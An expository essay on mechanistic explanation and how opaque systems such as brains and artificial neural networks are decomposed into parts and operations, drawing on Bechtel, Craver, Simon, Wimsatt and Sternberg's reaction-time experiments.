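# Mechanistic explanation of opaque cognitive systems: decomposition, levels and local regularities

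## What is a mechanistic explanation, and when is a system opaque?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by identifying its parts, what each part does, and how the parts work together. Physiologists and cell biologists explain most things this way, and over about the past thirty years philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what such an explanation requires. Psychologists and neuroscientists apply the method to minds and brains, and more recently researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks. These systems are harder to explain than a pump or a clock because nobody can tell how they work just by looking at them.

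*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to an end state. Its main examples are signalling between nerve cells and the making of proteins. *Explanation* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005) similarly defines a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation, and whose working as a whole is responsible for one or more phenomena. But Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that describing a start and a finish encourages people to picture a straight line of steps, when a biological mechanism constantly responds to the larger mechanism around it. Other philosophers dropped the word "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms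 in Science* (2015), nearly every version includes a set of parts whose activities, in their particular arrangement, are responsible for a phenomenon.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the heart as their example. The phenomenon is the behaviour of the whole that is to be explained, in this case the pumping of blood. The components are the parts that contribute to it: four chambers, four valves and the blood itself. An operation is what a component does. The chambers contract and relax, and the valves stop blood from running backwards. Typically one component acts on another, as when a chamber contracts and moves the blood. The components can pump blood only if they are organised in the right way, in both space and time. On each side, the blood has to pass from an atrium through a valve to a ventricle, and from there through another valve into an artery. The chambers must also contract in the right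 order, and other parts, including the heart's pacemaker, control the timing.

The phenomenon being explained determines what counts as a component. A heart pumps blood but also makes a thumping noise, and someone explaining the noise would divide the heart differently and leave out some of what matters for pumping.

### Laws and mechanisms

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers had a different account of explanation, the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "having to do with laws"). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Gustav Hempel (1905—1997)*, to explain a fact is to deduce a statement of that fact from true premises, made up of scientific laws and suitable initial conditions. Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 essay gives the example of a thermometer in hot water. The initial conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury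 and that it is in hot water. The laws describe how mercury and glass expand with heat and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws imply that the mercury rises.

One trouble with the model is that a fact can be deduced from things that do not explain it. The length of a flagpole's shadow follows from the pole's height and the position of the sun, but one can also deduce the height from the shadow and the sun's position, and the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, a falling barometer helps predict a storm but does not explain it.

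Bechtel and Abrahamsen add an objection from biology, that a law can describe what happens without explaining it. When cells extract energy from food, they produce at most three molecules of ATP, the cell's energy store, for each molecule of oxygen they consume. This limit could be called a law, but the explanation for it is that the main process that forms ATP occurs three times within the sequence of reactions that uses up the oxygen. Biologists also tend to write about mechanisms rather than laws. A search of article titles found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", and none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis".

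Laws still have a role in mechanistic explanation. Machamer and colleagues point out that Ohm's law helps to describe how nerve cells work, though no law describes how proteins bind to DNA. Bechtel and Abrahamsen claim that in many cases the search for an explanation is a search for the mechanism, but they don't think that every explanation in science, or even in biology, is mechanistic.

The philosophers who made this case around 2000 drew on older work. In 1969 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, described complex systems as hierarchies of parts that interact much more strongly within groups than between them. In the early 1970s the biologist Stuart Kauffman wrote about how biologists explain an organism by showing how its parts work together. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, connected such ideas to the debate over whether higher-level sciences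 reduce to lower ones. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson then combined these ideas in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), a study of how scientists divide systems into parts and assign tasks to them.

### Functional analysis

A strategy closely related to mechanistic explanation leaves the parts unspecified. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) describes explaining a system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities, exercised in an order that a flow chart could show. Its plainest example is an assembly line, which can make the product because each station can do its own task and the tasks happen in the right sequence. Circuit diagrams in electronics have the same form. Each symbol stands for any physical object with a certain capacity, so the diagram explains what the device can do without specifying what it is made of.

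Cummins held that an analysis of this kind is more interesting the simpler the subcapacities are than the capacity being analysed, and the more they differ from it in type. Larger differences require a more elaborate organisation to explain how the subcapacities produce the capacity. By this standard, an account of solving logic problems in terms of storing ones and zeros is worth far more than an account of the noise of the circulation as the sum of the noises of its parts. This is why Cummins thought the strategy so attractive for the study of thinking.

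The weakness is that many different sets of steps can yield the same capacity. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers, but that is not how most people multiply. The example comes from Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, who objects that Cummins sometimes writes as if any sequence of steps from input to output would do as an explanation. (Elsewhere, Craver grants, Cummins insists that the analysis must end in real neurological mechanisms.)

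Philosophers still disagree about whether functional analysis is an unfinished mechanistic explanation or something separate. In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that it is unfinished, and that adding the missing structure turns it into a mechanistic explanation. Opponents reply that differently built systems can go through the same steps, so generalisations about the steps may hold where generalisations about the parts fail (recounted in Rumana 2025, *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*). They also cite a memory experiment that the psychologist Saul Sternberg published in 1969. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, judged whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether it had been there or not, and Sternberg inferred that they had gone through the whole list before answering. If the question is only why the two times are equal, that answer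 seems to be enough, even though it doesn't mention anatomy.

Rumana concedes the point for narrow questions like this one and for general types of behaviour, and defends the 2011 argument only for the full explanation of a single piece of behaviour. Even there, Rumana thinks the argument's success depends on whether one can define a task independently of the mechanism that performs it. However functional analysis is classified, it does not by itself show which parts carry out the steps.

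### How it came about and what it consists of

An etiological explanation gives the causal history of an event, while a constitutive explanation describes what goes on inside a system as it does something. When a balloon expands, an etiological explanation is that somebody heated it, and a constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside now move faster and strike the rubber with greater force. The philosopher Wesley Salmon drew this distinction in 1984 but developed only the etiological side, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents much of the later work on mechanisms as an attempt to develop the constitutive side. An etiological explanation can be good without describing any mechanism. For example, smoking explains a case of lung cancer even for someone who doesn't know how smoke damages cells.

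Cummins found a related confusion among earlier writers on functions, who assumed that stating a thing's function explains why it is there. He imagined a stone that falls from a ruined building, lodges upright in a mosaic, and serves the local people as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to cast a shadow, which has nothing to do with how it got there but helps explain how the larger system tells time. Similarly, a neural network's training history explains how it acquired an ability, but not how it exercises that ability.

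### Sketches, possible mechanisms and actual ones

A description of a mechanism can fall short by having gaps or by being false, and the two faults are independent of each other.

Machamer and colleagues call a description with gaps a sketch. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that showed the energy source and where in the cell the process happens, but no step that would put the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, in the right order. That gap was easy to see, but others are hidden by what Craver calls filler terms, words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" that name a kind of operation without giving any detail about it. Descriptions of cognitive systems are full of these terms. They are harmless as placeholders, but they create an illusion of understanding when people forget that they are placeholders.

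A 1954 proposal by the physicist George Gamow illustrates the other fault. He suggested that amino acids line up by fitting into holes of different shapes along the DNA molecule. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, a related molecule that biochemists had found at the site of synthesis. This was a possible mechanism, with parts, operations and the right end product, and it agreed with the evidence of the time. Later evidence showed that species with very different DNA have very similar RNA in their ribosomes, the bodies where cells assemble proteins and where most RNA is found. Such uniform RNA could hardly contain the variety of holes that different proteins would need. In the actual mechanism, one type of RNA carries the sequence from the DNA, another delivers the amino acids, and chemical bonds between the two set the order. Machamer and colleagues conclude that a description can make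 a phenomenon intelligible without being correct.

An accurate equation can leave the mechanism just as open. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which a nerve cell signals, based on the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *G*<sub>K</sub>*n*⁴(*V* − *V*<sub>K</sub>) + *G*<sub>Na</sub>*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*<sub>Na</sub>) + *G*<sub>l</sub>(*V* − *V*<sub>l</sub>)

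The total current *I* across the cell's membrane is the sum of four currents: one that charges the membrane (whose capacitance is *C*), a potassium current, a sodium current, and a small leak of other ions. *V* is the voltage relative to the resting state. Each *G* is the membrane's maximum conductance for an ion, and each *V* with a subscript is the voltage at which that ion's net flow stops. *n*, *m* and *h* change with voltage and time and determine how much of the conductance is in use. *m*³*h* can be read physically as the probability that three particles have moved into position to let sodium through and that no fourth particle is blocking the way.

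Hodgkin and Huxley had such a picture in mind, but refused to believe in it merely because their equations fitted the data. They wrote that equations of a very different form could probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. Craver agrees that the equations alone do not explain the pulse. They capture how conductance depends on voltage, which looks like causal information, but he argues that a formula does not show which of its variables are causes. For example, one can use the equation for a pendulum to calculate the length from the period as readily as the period from the length. This argument is convincing about the formula alone, but less convincing about the formula as used by physiologists who already knew that flows of ions produce the pulse. Craver allows that this background knowledge amounted to a partial explanation. Completing the explanation took decades. Between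 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists at biophysics meetings would routinely ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists have since isolated the channels, which are proteins that change shape to let ions through.

A description of the actual mechanism need not be complete. Craver himself holds that an ideally complete description would be too unwieldy to use and would enlighten nobody, although critics have accused mechanists of an obsession with detail. He and others require only that a constitutive explanation contain some correct information about what is inside the system, and how much is enough depends on the explanation's purpose.

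### Three kinds of opacity

The work on ion channels succeeded because researchers could eventually isolate the parts. With an opaque system, researchers cannot infer the workings directly from what they observe. This can happen for three different reasons.

A system may be closed, meaning that researchers can observe only its behaviour. Examples are a participant in Sternberg's experiment and an AI model that a company offers only through a chat window. Researchers can vary the inputs and record the outputs, which can support a functional analysis or a list of possible mechanisms, but they cannot observe any component directly.

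A system may instead be only partly measurable. Brains are the standard example, because instruments record from a small share of the cells or average over very many of them, and the recordings are noisy. An investigator who finds no trace of some operation may have measured in the wrong place.

Third, a system can be fully readable and still not understood. An engineer can record every voltage in a computer chip, and the owner of a trained neural network can print every number in it exactly. Such a system can still be opaque because a table of all its values does not show which groups of values form components, meaning parts that contribute to some phenomenon, or what operations those components perform. A chip's designers do know this, which is why researchers have used a microprocessor to test the methods of neuroscience. The same system can also be opaque in different ways to different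 people, as when an AI model is closed to its users and readable to its developer.

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. For a given input, each unit computes a value, its activation, from the activations of the units that feed into it. It multiplies each of these by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, usually with a constant of its own, and passes the sum through a fixed function: *a*<sub>j</sub> = *f*(Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub>). Training gradually adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs are good enough. The weights and constants then normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Early advocates of such networks compared units to nerve cells and changes of weight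 to changes at the junctions between cells. Craver notes that later debate showed how far these models are from real nervous tissue. This hardly matters for explaining the network itself, since the units and weights are its actual parts.

Researchers find out what a part contributes by intervening as well as observing. An intervention is a controlled change to one variable, made to see what else changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes or silences a component. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin blocks the channels through which sodium enters a nerve cell, and a cell treated with it produces no action potentials. In an artificial neural network, researchers can hold a unit's activation at zero and run the same input again. They can then undo the change and repeat the test under exactly the same conditions, which no one can do with a living brain.

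## How is a system divided into parts and operations?

Before researchers can silence a part of a system to see what changes, they have to decide what its parts are. There are countless ways to divide a brain or a trained network, and researchers would learn nothing from most of them. Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* describes how scientists have made this choice. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, presents their account as one of heuristics, which are shortcuts that make a search manageable by assuming something about the answer. When the assumption is false, the heuristic produces systematically wrong answers.

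Researchers can start with either a structural or a functional decomposition. A structural decomposition divides the system into physical components. In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cerebral cortex into several dozen areas according to how their cells are layered, without knowing what most of the areas did. A functional decomposition divides the system's activity into operations, as Sternberg did when he inferred from response times that people go through a remembered list item by item. Researchers then connect the two through localization, the hypothesis that a certain component carries out a certain operation. Ylikoski argues that without psychology, neuroscientists would not know what to localize, and that without neuroscience, psychologists would be left with many sets of operations that could all produce the same behaviour.

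### From single centres to integrated systems

The simplest hypothesis, a direct localization, assigns a whole capacity to one component. Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall claimed that the mind consists of 27 faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that the size of each organ shows in the shape of the skull. Paul Broca had much better evidence in 1861. As Bechtel recounts, he localized articulate speech in a region at the front of the left hemisphere because patients with damage there had lost it. But even a correct direct localization explains little, because it identifies which region produces speech, for example, but not how the region does so.

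A complex localization breaks a capacity into operations and assigns each to a different component. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage to a region of the temporal lobe who spoke fluently but understood little. He proposed that this region stores the sounds of words, that Broca's region stores the movements for saying them, and that nerve fibres connect the two. He therefore predicted that damage to the fibres alone would leave a patient fluent and able to understand speech but prone to using the wrong words, because the sounds would no longer guide the movements. Physicians later described patients of roughly this kind, although researchers have since revised both the anatomy and the list of operations.

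Complex localization requires that each component's operation make sense when studied in isolation. According to Ylikoski, an operation may be spread over several separate regions, and one region may perform the same operation for many different tasks. Processing need not be linear either, though linear processing is easier to analyse. Critics of brain localization often attack a stronger version than this.

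That requirement is harder to meet in an integrated system, where what a component does depends heavily on the others. The study of fermentation went through all three stages. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without any living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Over the next four decades biochemists replaced zymase with a sequence of about a dozen reactions, most with their own enzyme. The reactions also depend on one another out of order. Two early reactions use up ATP, which later ones make. A reaction in the middle uses up a carrier molecule, NAD⁺, which the last reaction restores, so if the last one stops, the middle one soon stops too. A list of the enzymes and what each does in a test tube would omit these dependencies.

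*Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, examines a challenge to explanation by decomposition. Biochemists analyse the parts of a pathway separately and assume that the results will explain how the whole pathway behaves over time, but this requires a modular structure that pathways may lack.

Buchner's zymase was still a useful mistake. A simple hypothesis can go wrong in only a few places, so when it fails, investigators can often find out which operation they had failed to divide. They learn much less from the failure of a complicated hypothesis, which can fail in many more ways. For this reason Ylikoski doesn't regard failed localizations in the brain as a reason to give up on localization, though repeated failure would eventually justify suspecting that the brain, or some part of it, can't be decomposed in this way.

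### Near-decomposability

Studying components one at a time saves a lot of work when it is possible. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about 500, because each dial can be solved separately. The paper also describes the kind of system that permits such savings.

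In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact much more strongly within groups than between groups. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Over the long run, a room is affected by the average temperature of other rooms but not by the details of their cubicles, so one thermometer per room is enough.

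The mathematics is easy to follow with four variables in two pairs. Each variable moves towards the others at a rate proportional to the difference between them. The constant of proportionality, the coupling, is 1 within a pair and 0.01 between pairs. For the first variable:

d*x*₁/d*t* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + 0.01(*x*₃ − *x*₁) + 0.01(*x*₄ − *x*₁)

The equation for *x*₂ has the same form, with *x*₁ and *x*₂ exchanged. Subtracting it from the first gives the change in the difference within the pair:

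d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = −2.02(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Now let *A* be the average of the first pair and *B* the average of the second. When the equations within each pair are added, the strong couplings cancel out, which leaves d*A*/d*t* = 0.02(*B* − *A*) and d*B*/d*t* = 0.02(*A* − *B*). Therefore:

d(*A* − *B*)/d*t* = −0.04(*A* − *B*)

A difference within a pair halves every 0.34 units of time, while the difference between the pairs takes about 17 units to halve. Suppose that the variables start at 10 and 6 in one pair and 3 and 1 in the other:

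| Time | Coupling 0.01 between pairs | Coupling 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 6 and 3, 1 | 10, 6 and 3, 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.67, 7.21 and 2.42, 1.70 | 5.68, 5.14 and 4.73, 4.46 |
| 2 | 7.80, 7.73 and 2.25, 2.21 | 5.00, 5.00 and 5.00, 5.00 |
| 100 | 5.05, 5.05 and 4.95, 4.95 | 5.00, 5.00 and 5.00, 5.00 |

Ignoring the second pair completely gives predictions of 8.74 and 7.26 for the first pair at time 0.5, which are close to the true values. From time 2 onwards, a single number for each pair describes the system almost perfectly. Neither simplification works when every coupling is 1. Both rates are then 4, so all the differences shrink at the same rate and the system's behaviour doesn't favour any one way of grouping the four variables. Pairing *x*₁ with *x*₃ would be just as good as pairing it with *x*₂.

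The groups in a real system depend on where an investigator draws the line between strong and weak interactions. Simon suggests listing the strengths of all the bonds between atoms in a material. If only the strongest, covalent bonds, count as connections, the groups are molecules. Counting weaker bonds as well gives larger groups. He also warns against identifying groups by position alone. In most physical systems, things that interact strongly are close together, but nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, very specific interactions over long distances.

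### Would evolution produce such systems?

Simon admits that of all the systems one could imagine, hardly any are nearly decomposable. He nevertheless expected to find them throughout nature, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Each watch has 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption costs him only a few parts' work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000, because Simon allows Hora only five parts' work per attempt, when a completed unit takes ten.)

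The interruptions stand for whatever breaks up a chance collection of molecules before it becomes stable. Complex things can form much faster if stable intermediate parts form first, and this requires no designer. Simon does not take the numbers seriously as biology, but he concludes that most of the complex systems we find will be built from subsystems, which are built from smaller subsystems, because other kinds would not have had time to evolve.

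This explains how a system might come to be assembled in units, but not why the units should stay loosely connected afterwards. For atoms and molecules, Simon's separate explanation is that strong bonds get used up. Once the atoms in a water molecule have joined, they can form no further covalent bonds, and only weaker forces connect the molecule to its neighbours. Nothing comparable guarantees loose connections between the parts of an organism. *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who expected almost the opposite from evolution. Levins contrasted an engineer's circuit, whose parts can be fully understood in isolation, with systems whose parts have evolved together, where it may be hard even to decide what the relevant parts are.

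Simon also saw that people may find hierarchies everywhere partly because systems without them are too hard to observe and understand. He thought this explanation was at most half of the truth. Whether a particular system, such as a brain, is nearly decomposable has to be established by measurement.

### Aggregates and organisation

Weak interactions between groups make a system easier to study, but an explanation still has to include how the parts are arranged. There are a few properties for which arrangement makes no difference, and Wimsatt uses these as a baseline. A property of a whole is aggregative, meaning that it is nothing more than the sum of what the parts contribute, if it satisfies four conditions:

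- Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, leaves the property as it was.
- Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
- Taking the system apart and regrouping the parts leaves the property as it was.
- The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

Mass satisfies all four conditions. Volume does not, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately. Human haemoglobin fails to meet the last condition because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than four separate units would.

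Wimsatt's main example is a chain of amplifiers. In an ideal chain, the total amplification is the product of the individual amplifications, whatever their order. Real amplifiers have a maximum output, so their order can matter. Suppose that one amplifier doubles its input but cannot produce more than 10, and another multiplies its input by ten but cannot produce more than 100. Given an input of 6, the chain produces 100 if the doubler comes first and 10 if it comes last. Even with ideal amplifiers, order is guaranteed not to matter only if they are all connected in a single line. If some are connected side by side, exchanging two of them can change the result.

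An electronic oscillator is further still from being an aggregate. An engineer can build one by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way, but none of these components does anything like oscillating on its own. A list of parts and their individual masses fully explains a system's mass, whereas a list of an oscillator's parts and their individual properties isn't enough to tell whether it will oscillate. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, calls a property emergent when it depends on organisation in this way. A property that is emergent in this modest sense can still be explained completely by the parts and how they interact.

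### The choice of phenomenon

Researchers must choose a property or behaviour to explain before they can begin any of these tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kauffman with first stating that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon. Explaining the heart's pumping can call for a different division into parts than explaining its noise, so there is no single complete list of an organism's components.

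In *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them*, Kauffman (1971) argues that once biologists have described what an organism is doing, they can work out what its parts would have to do to bring that about, and then look for parts that do it. He opposes the idea that scientific hypotheses arrive in mysterious flashes, like the chemist Kekulé's vision of a snake biting its own tail.

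If scientists describe a phenomenon badly, they will derive the wrong operations from it and fail to localize them, however good their instruments are. Ylikoski illustrates this with a 2004 suggestion by Cummins and two colleagues that what scientists call the visual system may be a collection of mostly independent systems, few of which help to build a conscious three-dimensional picture of the world. Most would instead provide quick, rough links between what an animal sees and what it does. If so, a scientist looking for each region's contribution to the picture would find that many regions contribute nothing, and might wrongly conclude that vision cannot be localized.

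### The carving objection

Choosing a phenomenon rules out many divisions of a system but leaves many others. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no principle for choosing among the rest. The example is a nerve cell that releases chemical transmitters at one end when others reach its receiving end. In the textbook explanation, the arriving transmitters open channels in the membrane, sodium enters, and the resulting change in voltage opens more channels further along. When the change reaches the far end, calcium enters and the cell releases its own transmitters.

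The rival explanation divides the cell into four chunks, each about a quarter of its length. Arriving transmitters change the state of the first chunk, each chunk then changes the next, and the fourth releases transmitters. This describes real parts in the right order, with real causal connections between them, but it is plainly a bad explanation. Franklin-Hall asks which standard it violates.

Craver's standards for components do not exclude a quarter of a cell. Scientists should be able to detect a component with several independent kinds of device, and the devices that measure channels can also measure a quarter of a cell. They should be able to use the component to change something else, and stimulating a quarter of a cell changes the rest. The component should also exist under natural conditions, as a quarter of a cell does. Craver also proposes testing whether a part is relevant to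 a behaviour by changing the part to affect the whole and changing the whole to affect the part. This test does not exclude a quarter of a cell either.

The most promising standard is that components should have stable properties. If any degree of stability is enough, quarters of a cell qualify as components. If components must be as stable as possible, only explanations in terms of fundamental physics will be acceptable, because proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall tries a compromise, in which a component's relevant properties must remain stable wherever the behaviour of the whole does. This still admits quarters, because a quarter's ability to pass the signal on is as stable as the cell's. Franklin-Hall also rejects accepting whatever parts competent scientists use, because that would turn a theory of explanation into a report on what scientists do.

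The best reply combines several ideas from older work, including Cummins's preference for explaining a capacity by operations that are simpler than it and different in kind. Each quarter of the cell receives a signal and passes it on, as the whole cell does, so dividing the cell into quarters has the same fault as a direct localization. Opening a channel is simpler than passing on a signal and different in kind.

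Near-decomposability is another reason to reject quarters as parts. The boundary between two quarters runs through continuous membrane and fluid, and ions cross it as easily as they move on either side. A channel protein has a real boundary in Simon's sense, because the bonds that hold it together are much stronger than the forces between it and the surrounding membrane.

Wimsatt also proposes using the conditions for aggregativity to choose between decompositions. Investigators try different ways of dividing a system and prefer those that come closest to satisfying the conditions, because these lead to simpler generalisations that depend less on context. In genetics, for example, the phenomenon might be how often each combination of genes turns up in eggs and sperm. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, so moving a gene to another chromosome changes the result. Interchanging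 whole chromosomes does not, which makes them better units for this purpose. In the nerve cell, one sodium channel can replace another of the same type, but the receiving quarter cannot replace the quarter that releases transmitters.

These standards are enough to reject quarter-cells without relying on what scientists happen to approve of. They do not fully answer Franklin-Hall, because they come in degrees and can conflict. They also do not determine where decomposition should stop, since atoms too have strong internal bonds and are interchangeable. Wimsatt expects that some evolved systems will need several decompositions at once, and warns that researchers often make a system look simpler than it is by studying it under special conditions that they later forget. Franklin-Hall judges the mechanists' account to be half-told, which is milder than calling it false, and this judgment still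 seems right on the question of a single correct division.

### The circadian clock

Biologists have often managed well without a general answer to that question. One of their clearest successes is explaining the circadian clock, which keeps many behaviours and bodily functions on a cycle of about 24 hours even when an animal has no daylight. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer reported three strains of mutant fruit fly, one with a cycle of about 19 hours, one with a cycle of about 28 hours, and one with no regular cycle. All three mutations were in the same gene, later named *period*.

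In mammals, researchers traced the main clock to the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small group of cells deep in the brain. *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* describes their finding that many of these cells are themselves clocks. Each clock's components include the genes *Per* and *Cry* and the proteins made from them, PER and CRY. The two proteins bind together, enter the cell's nucleus, and inhibit those genes, so protein production falls. As the existing proteins break down, the inhibition weakens and production rises again.

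It is tempting to stop there, because the story sounds like a cycle. But a process that inhibits itself can also settle at a constant level, as a room with a good thermostat does. Consider the simplest version, where *m* is the amount of messenger RNA (the copy of the gene from which the cell makes protein) and *p* is the amount of protein:

d*m*/d*t* = *f*(*p*) − *am*  and  d*p*/d*t* = *bm* − *cp*

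Here *f* falls as *p* rises, and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. This loop cannot keep oscillating, whatever the values of the constants. Each possible state is a point on a plane, with *m* along one axis and *p* along the other. Under the equations, the area of any patch of this plane shrinks steadily at the rate *a* + *c*. A permanent cycle would be a closed curve, and the area inside it would have to stay constant, which is impossible. So finding a gene and a protein that inhibits it does not yet explain a rhythm.

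Recomposition is the step of putting the components back together to find out whether they would produce the phenomenon. In 1995 Albert Goldbeter did this for the fly's clock with a mathematical model of five quantities. These were the messenger RNA, PER in the nucleus, and PER outside the nucleus with no, one or two phosphate groups attached. The equation for the messenger RNA, *M*, shows how the loop closes:

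d*M*/d*t* = *v*<sub>s</sub>*K*<sup>*n*</sup>/(*K*<sup>*n*</sup> + *P*<sub>N</sub><sup>*n*</sup>) − *v*<sub>m</sub>*M*/(*K*<sub>m</sub> + *M*)

The first term is production, which falls as the amount of PER in the nucleus, *P*<sub>N</sub>, rises above the threshold *K*. The exponent *n* determines how sharply it falls. The second term is breakdown, whose rate levels off at a maximum when messenger RNA is abundant. The extra stages delay the inhibition, so production overshoots before PER can reduce it. With suitable parameter values, the five quantities rise and fall indefinitely with a period close to 24 hours, while with other values they settle at steady levels.

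The model showed that components of this kind, organised in this way, can produce a lasting rhythm. Many of the rates had not been measured, so Goldbeter had to choose them, which left open whether the rates in a real fly's cells have the values needed to produce the rhythm.

A rhythm in one cell is also not enough to produce a rhythm in an animal. The cells of the suprachiasmatic nucleus must synchronize with one another, receive information about light so that the clock matches local time, and pass the rhythm on to the rest of the body. *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* argues that researchers could not discover these operations by studying genes and proteins inside a single cell, and need different tools.

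## What can be inferred when only behaviour is observed?

Investigators of a closed system have to work from its inputs, its outputs and the time between them. Psychologists were in this position for most of their subject's history, and they developed two main ways of dividing a mental process into operations. One relies on reaction times, and the other on what people can and cannot do after brain damage. Both have produced detailed functional decompositions, but it has also been proved that very different mechanisms can fit the same behaviour exactly.

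### Subtracting reaction times

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders published a method for timing a mental operation by comparing two tasks that differ only in whether they require it. In his simplest task, a person makes a fixed response to a known signal. In a second, several signals can occur and the person responds to only one, and so must tell them apart. In a third, every signal has its own response, so the person must also choose a response. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the average times are 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds. By subtraction, telling the signals apart takes 40 milliseconds and choosing a response takes 50.

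This works only if adding an operation leaves the others unchanged. But people can prepare a response in advance only when they know which one they will have to make, so the movement itself may be slower in the third task, where they have to choose. The 50 milliseconds would then include that delay as well as the time taken to choose. The investigator also has to know in advance which operations each task requires. Sanders reports in *Reaction Processes* that when psychologists revived the idea of successive stages in the late 1960s, they realized that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis.

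Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, varied how many times people had to perform an operation instead of whether they had to perform it. The paper reports the first published version of the memory experiment that philosophers cite in defence of functional analysis. Eight students saw a random series of one to six digits, each for 1.2 seconds. A warning signal followed two seconds later, and then a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. They then recalled the series in order, which confirmed that they had remembered it. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials.

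The average time rose almost linearly, by 38 milliseconds for each digit in the series, from a base of 397. A series of one digit took about 435 milliseconds and a series of six about 625. Sternberg took the 38 milliseconds to be the time needed to compare the test digit with one remembered digit, and the 397 to cover everything else, such as seeing the test digit and moving the lever. In a second experiment, six students used the same set of one, two or four digits for 180 trials in a row. The time again rose by 38 milliseconds per digit, so practice with a particular set had not sped up the search.

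Someone who stopped searching on finding a match would need (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average when a series of *s* digits contained the test digit, and *s* comparisons when it did not. The line for "yes" answers would then be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. For series of two to six digits, the two slopes differed by 3 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3. Because the slopes were nearly equal, Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list. Continuing after a match could save time if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the search.

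*Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2023) points out that both findings come from mean response times. These means can fall on a straight line even if some people search in another way. Sternberg's own analysis suggested that people's slopes really did differ, with a standard deviation of about 8 milliseconds per digit.

### Additive factors

In 1969 Sternberg proposed the additive-factors method, which doesn't require a task with an operation missing. The experimenter changes two features of a single task, known as factors, and checks whether their effects on reaction time add up. Here are some invented results for a memory search in which the test digit is clear or blurred and the list is short or long:

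| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 500 ms | 560 ms |
| Blurred digit | 540 ms | 600 ms |

Blurring the digit adds 40 milliseconds to the response time whether the list is short or long, and lengthening the list adds 60 whether the digit is clear or blurred, so the effects are additive. This is expected if people identify the digit first and then search the list, and if blurring slows only the identification and length slows only the search. The response time would then be the sum of the two durations and a constant, so changing one duration would not affect the other's contribution.

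Now suppose that the last cell is 650. Lengthening the list still adds 60 milliseconds when the digit is clear, but adds 110 when it is blurred. The factors interact, and the usual interpretation is that both affect at least one of the same operations. People might, for example, search with a blurred image of the digit, so every comparison takes longer.

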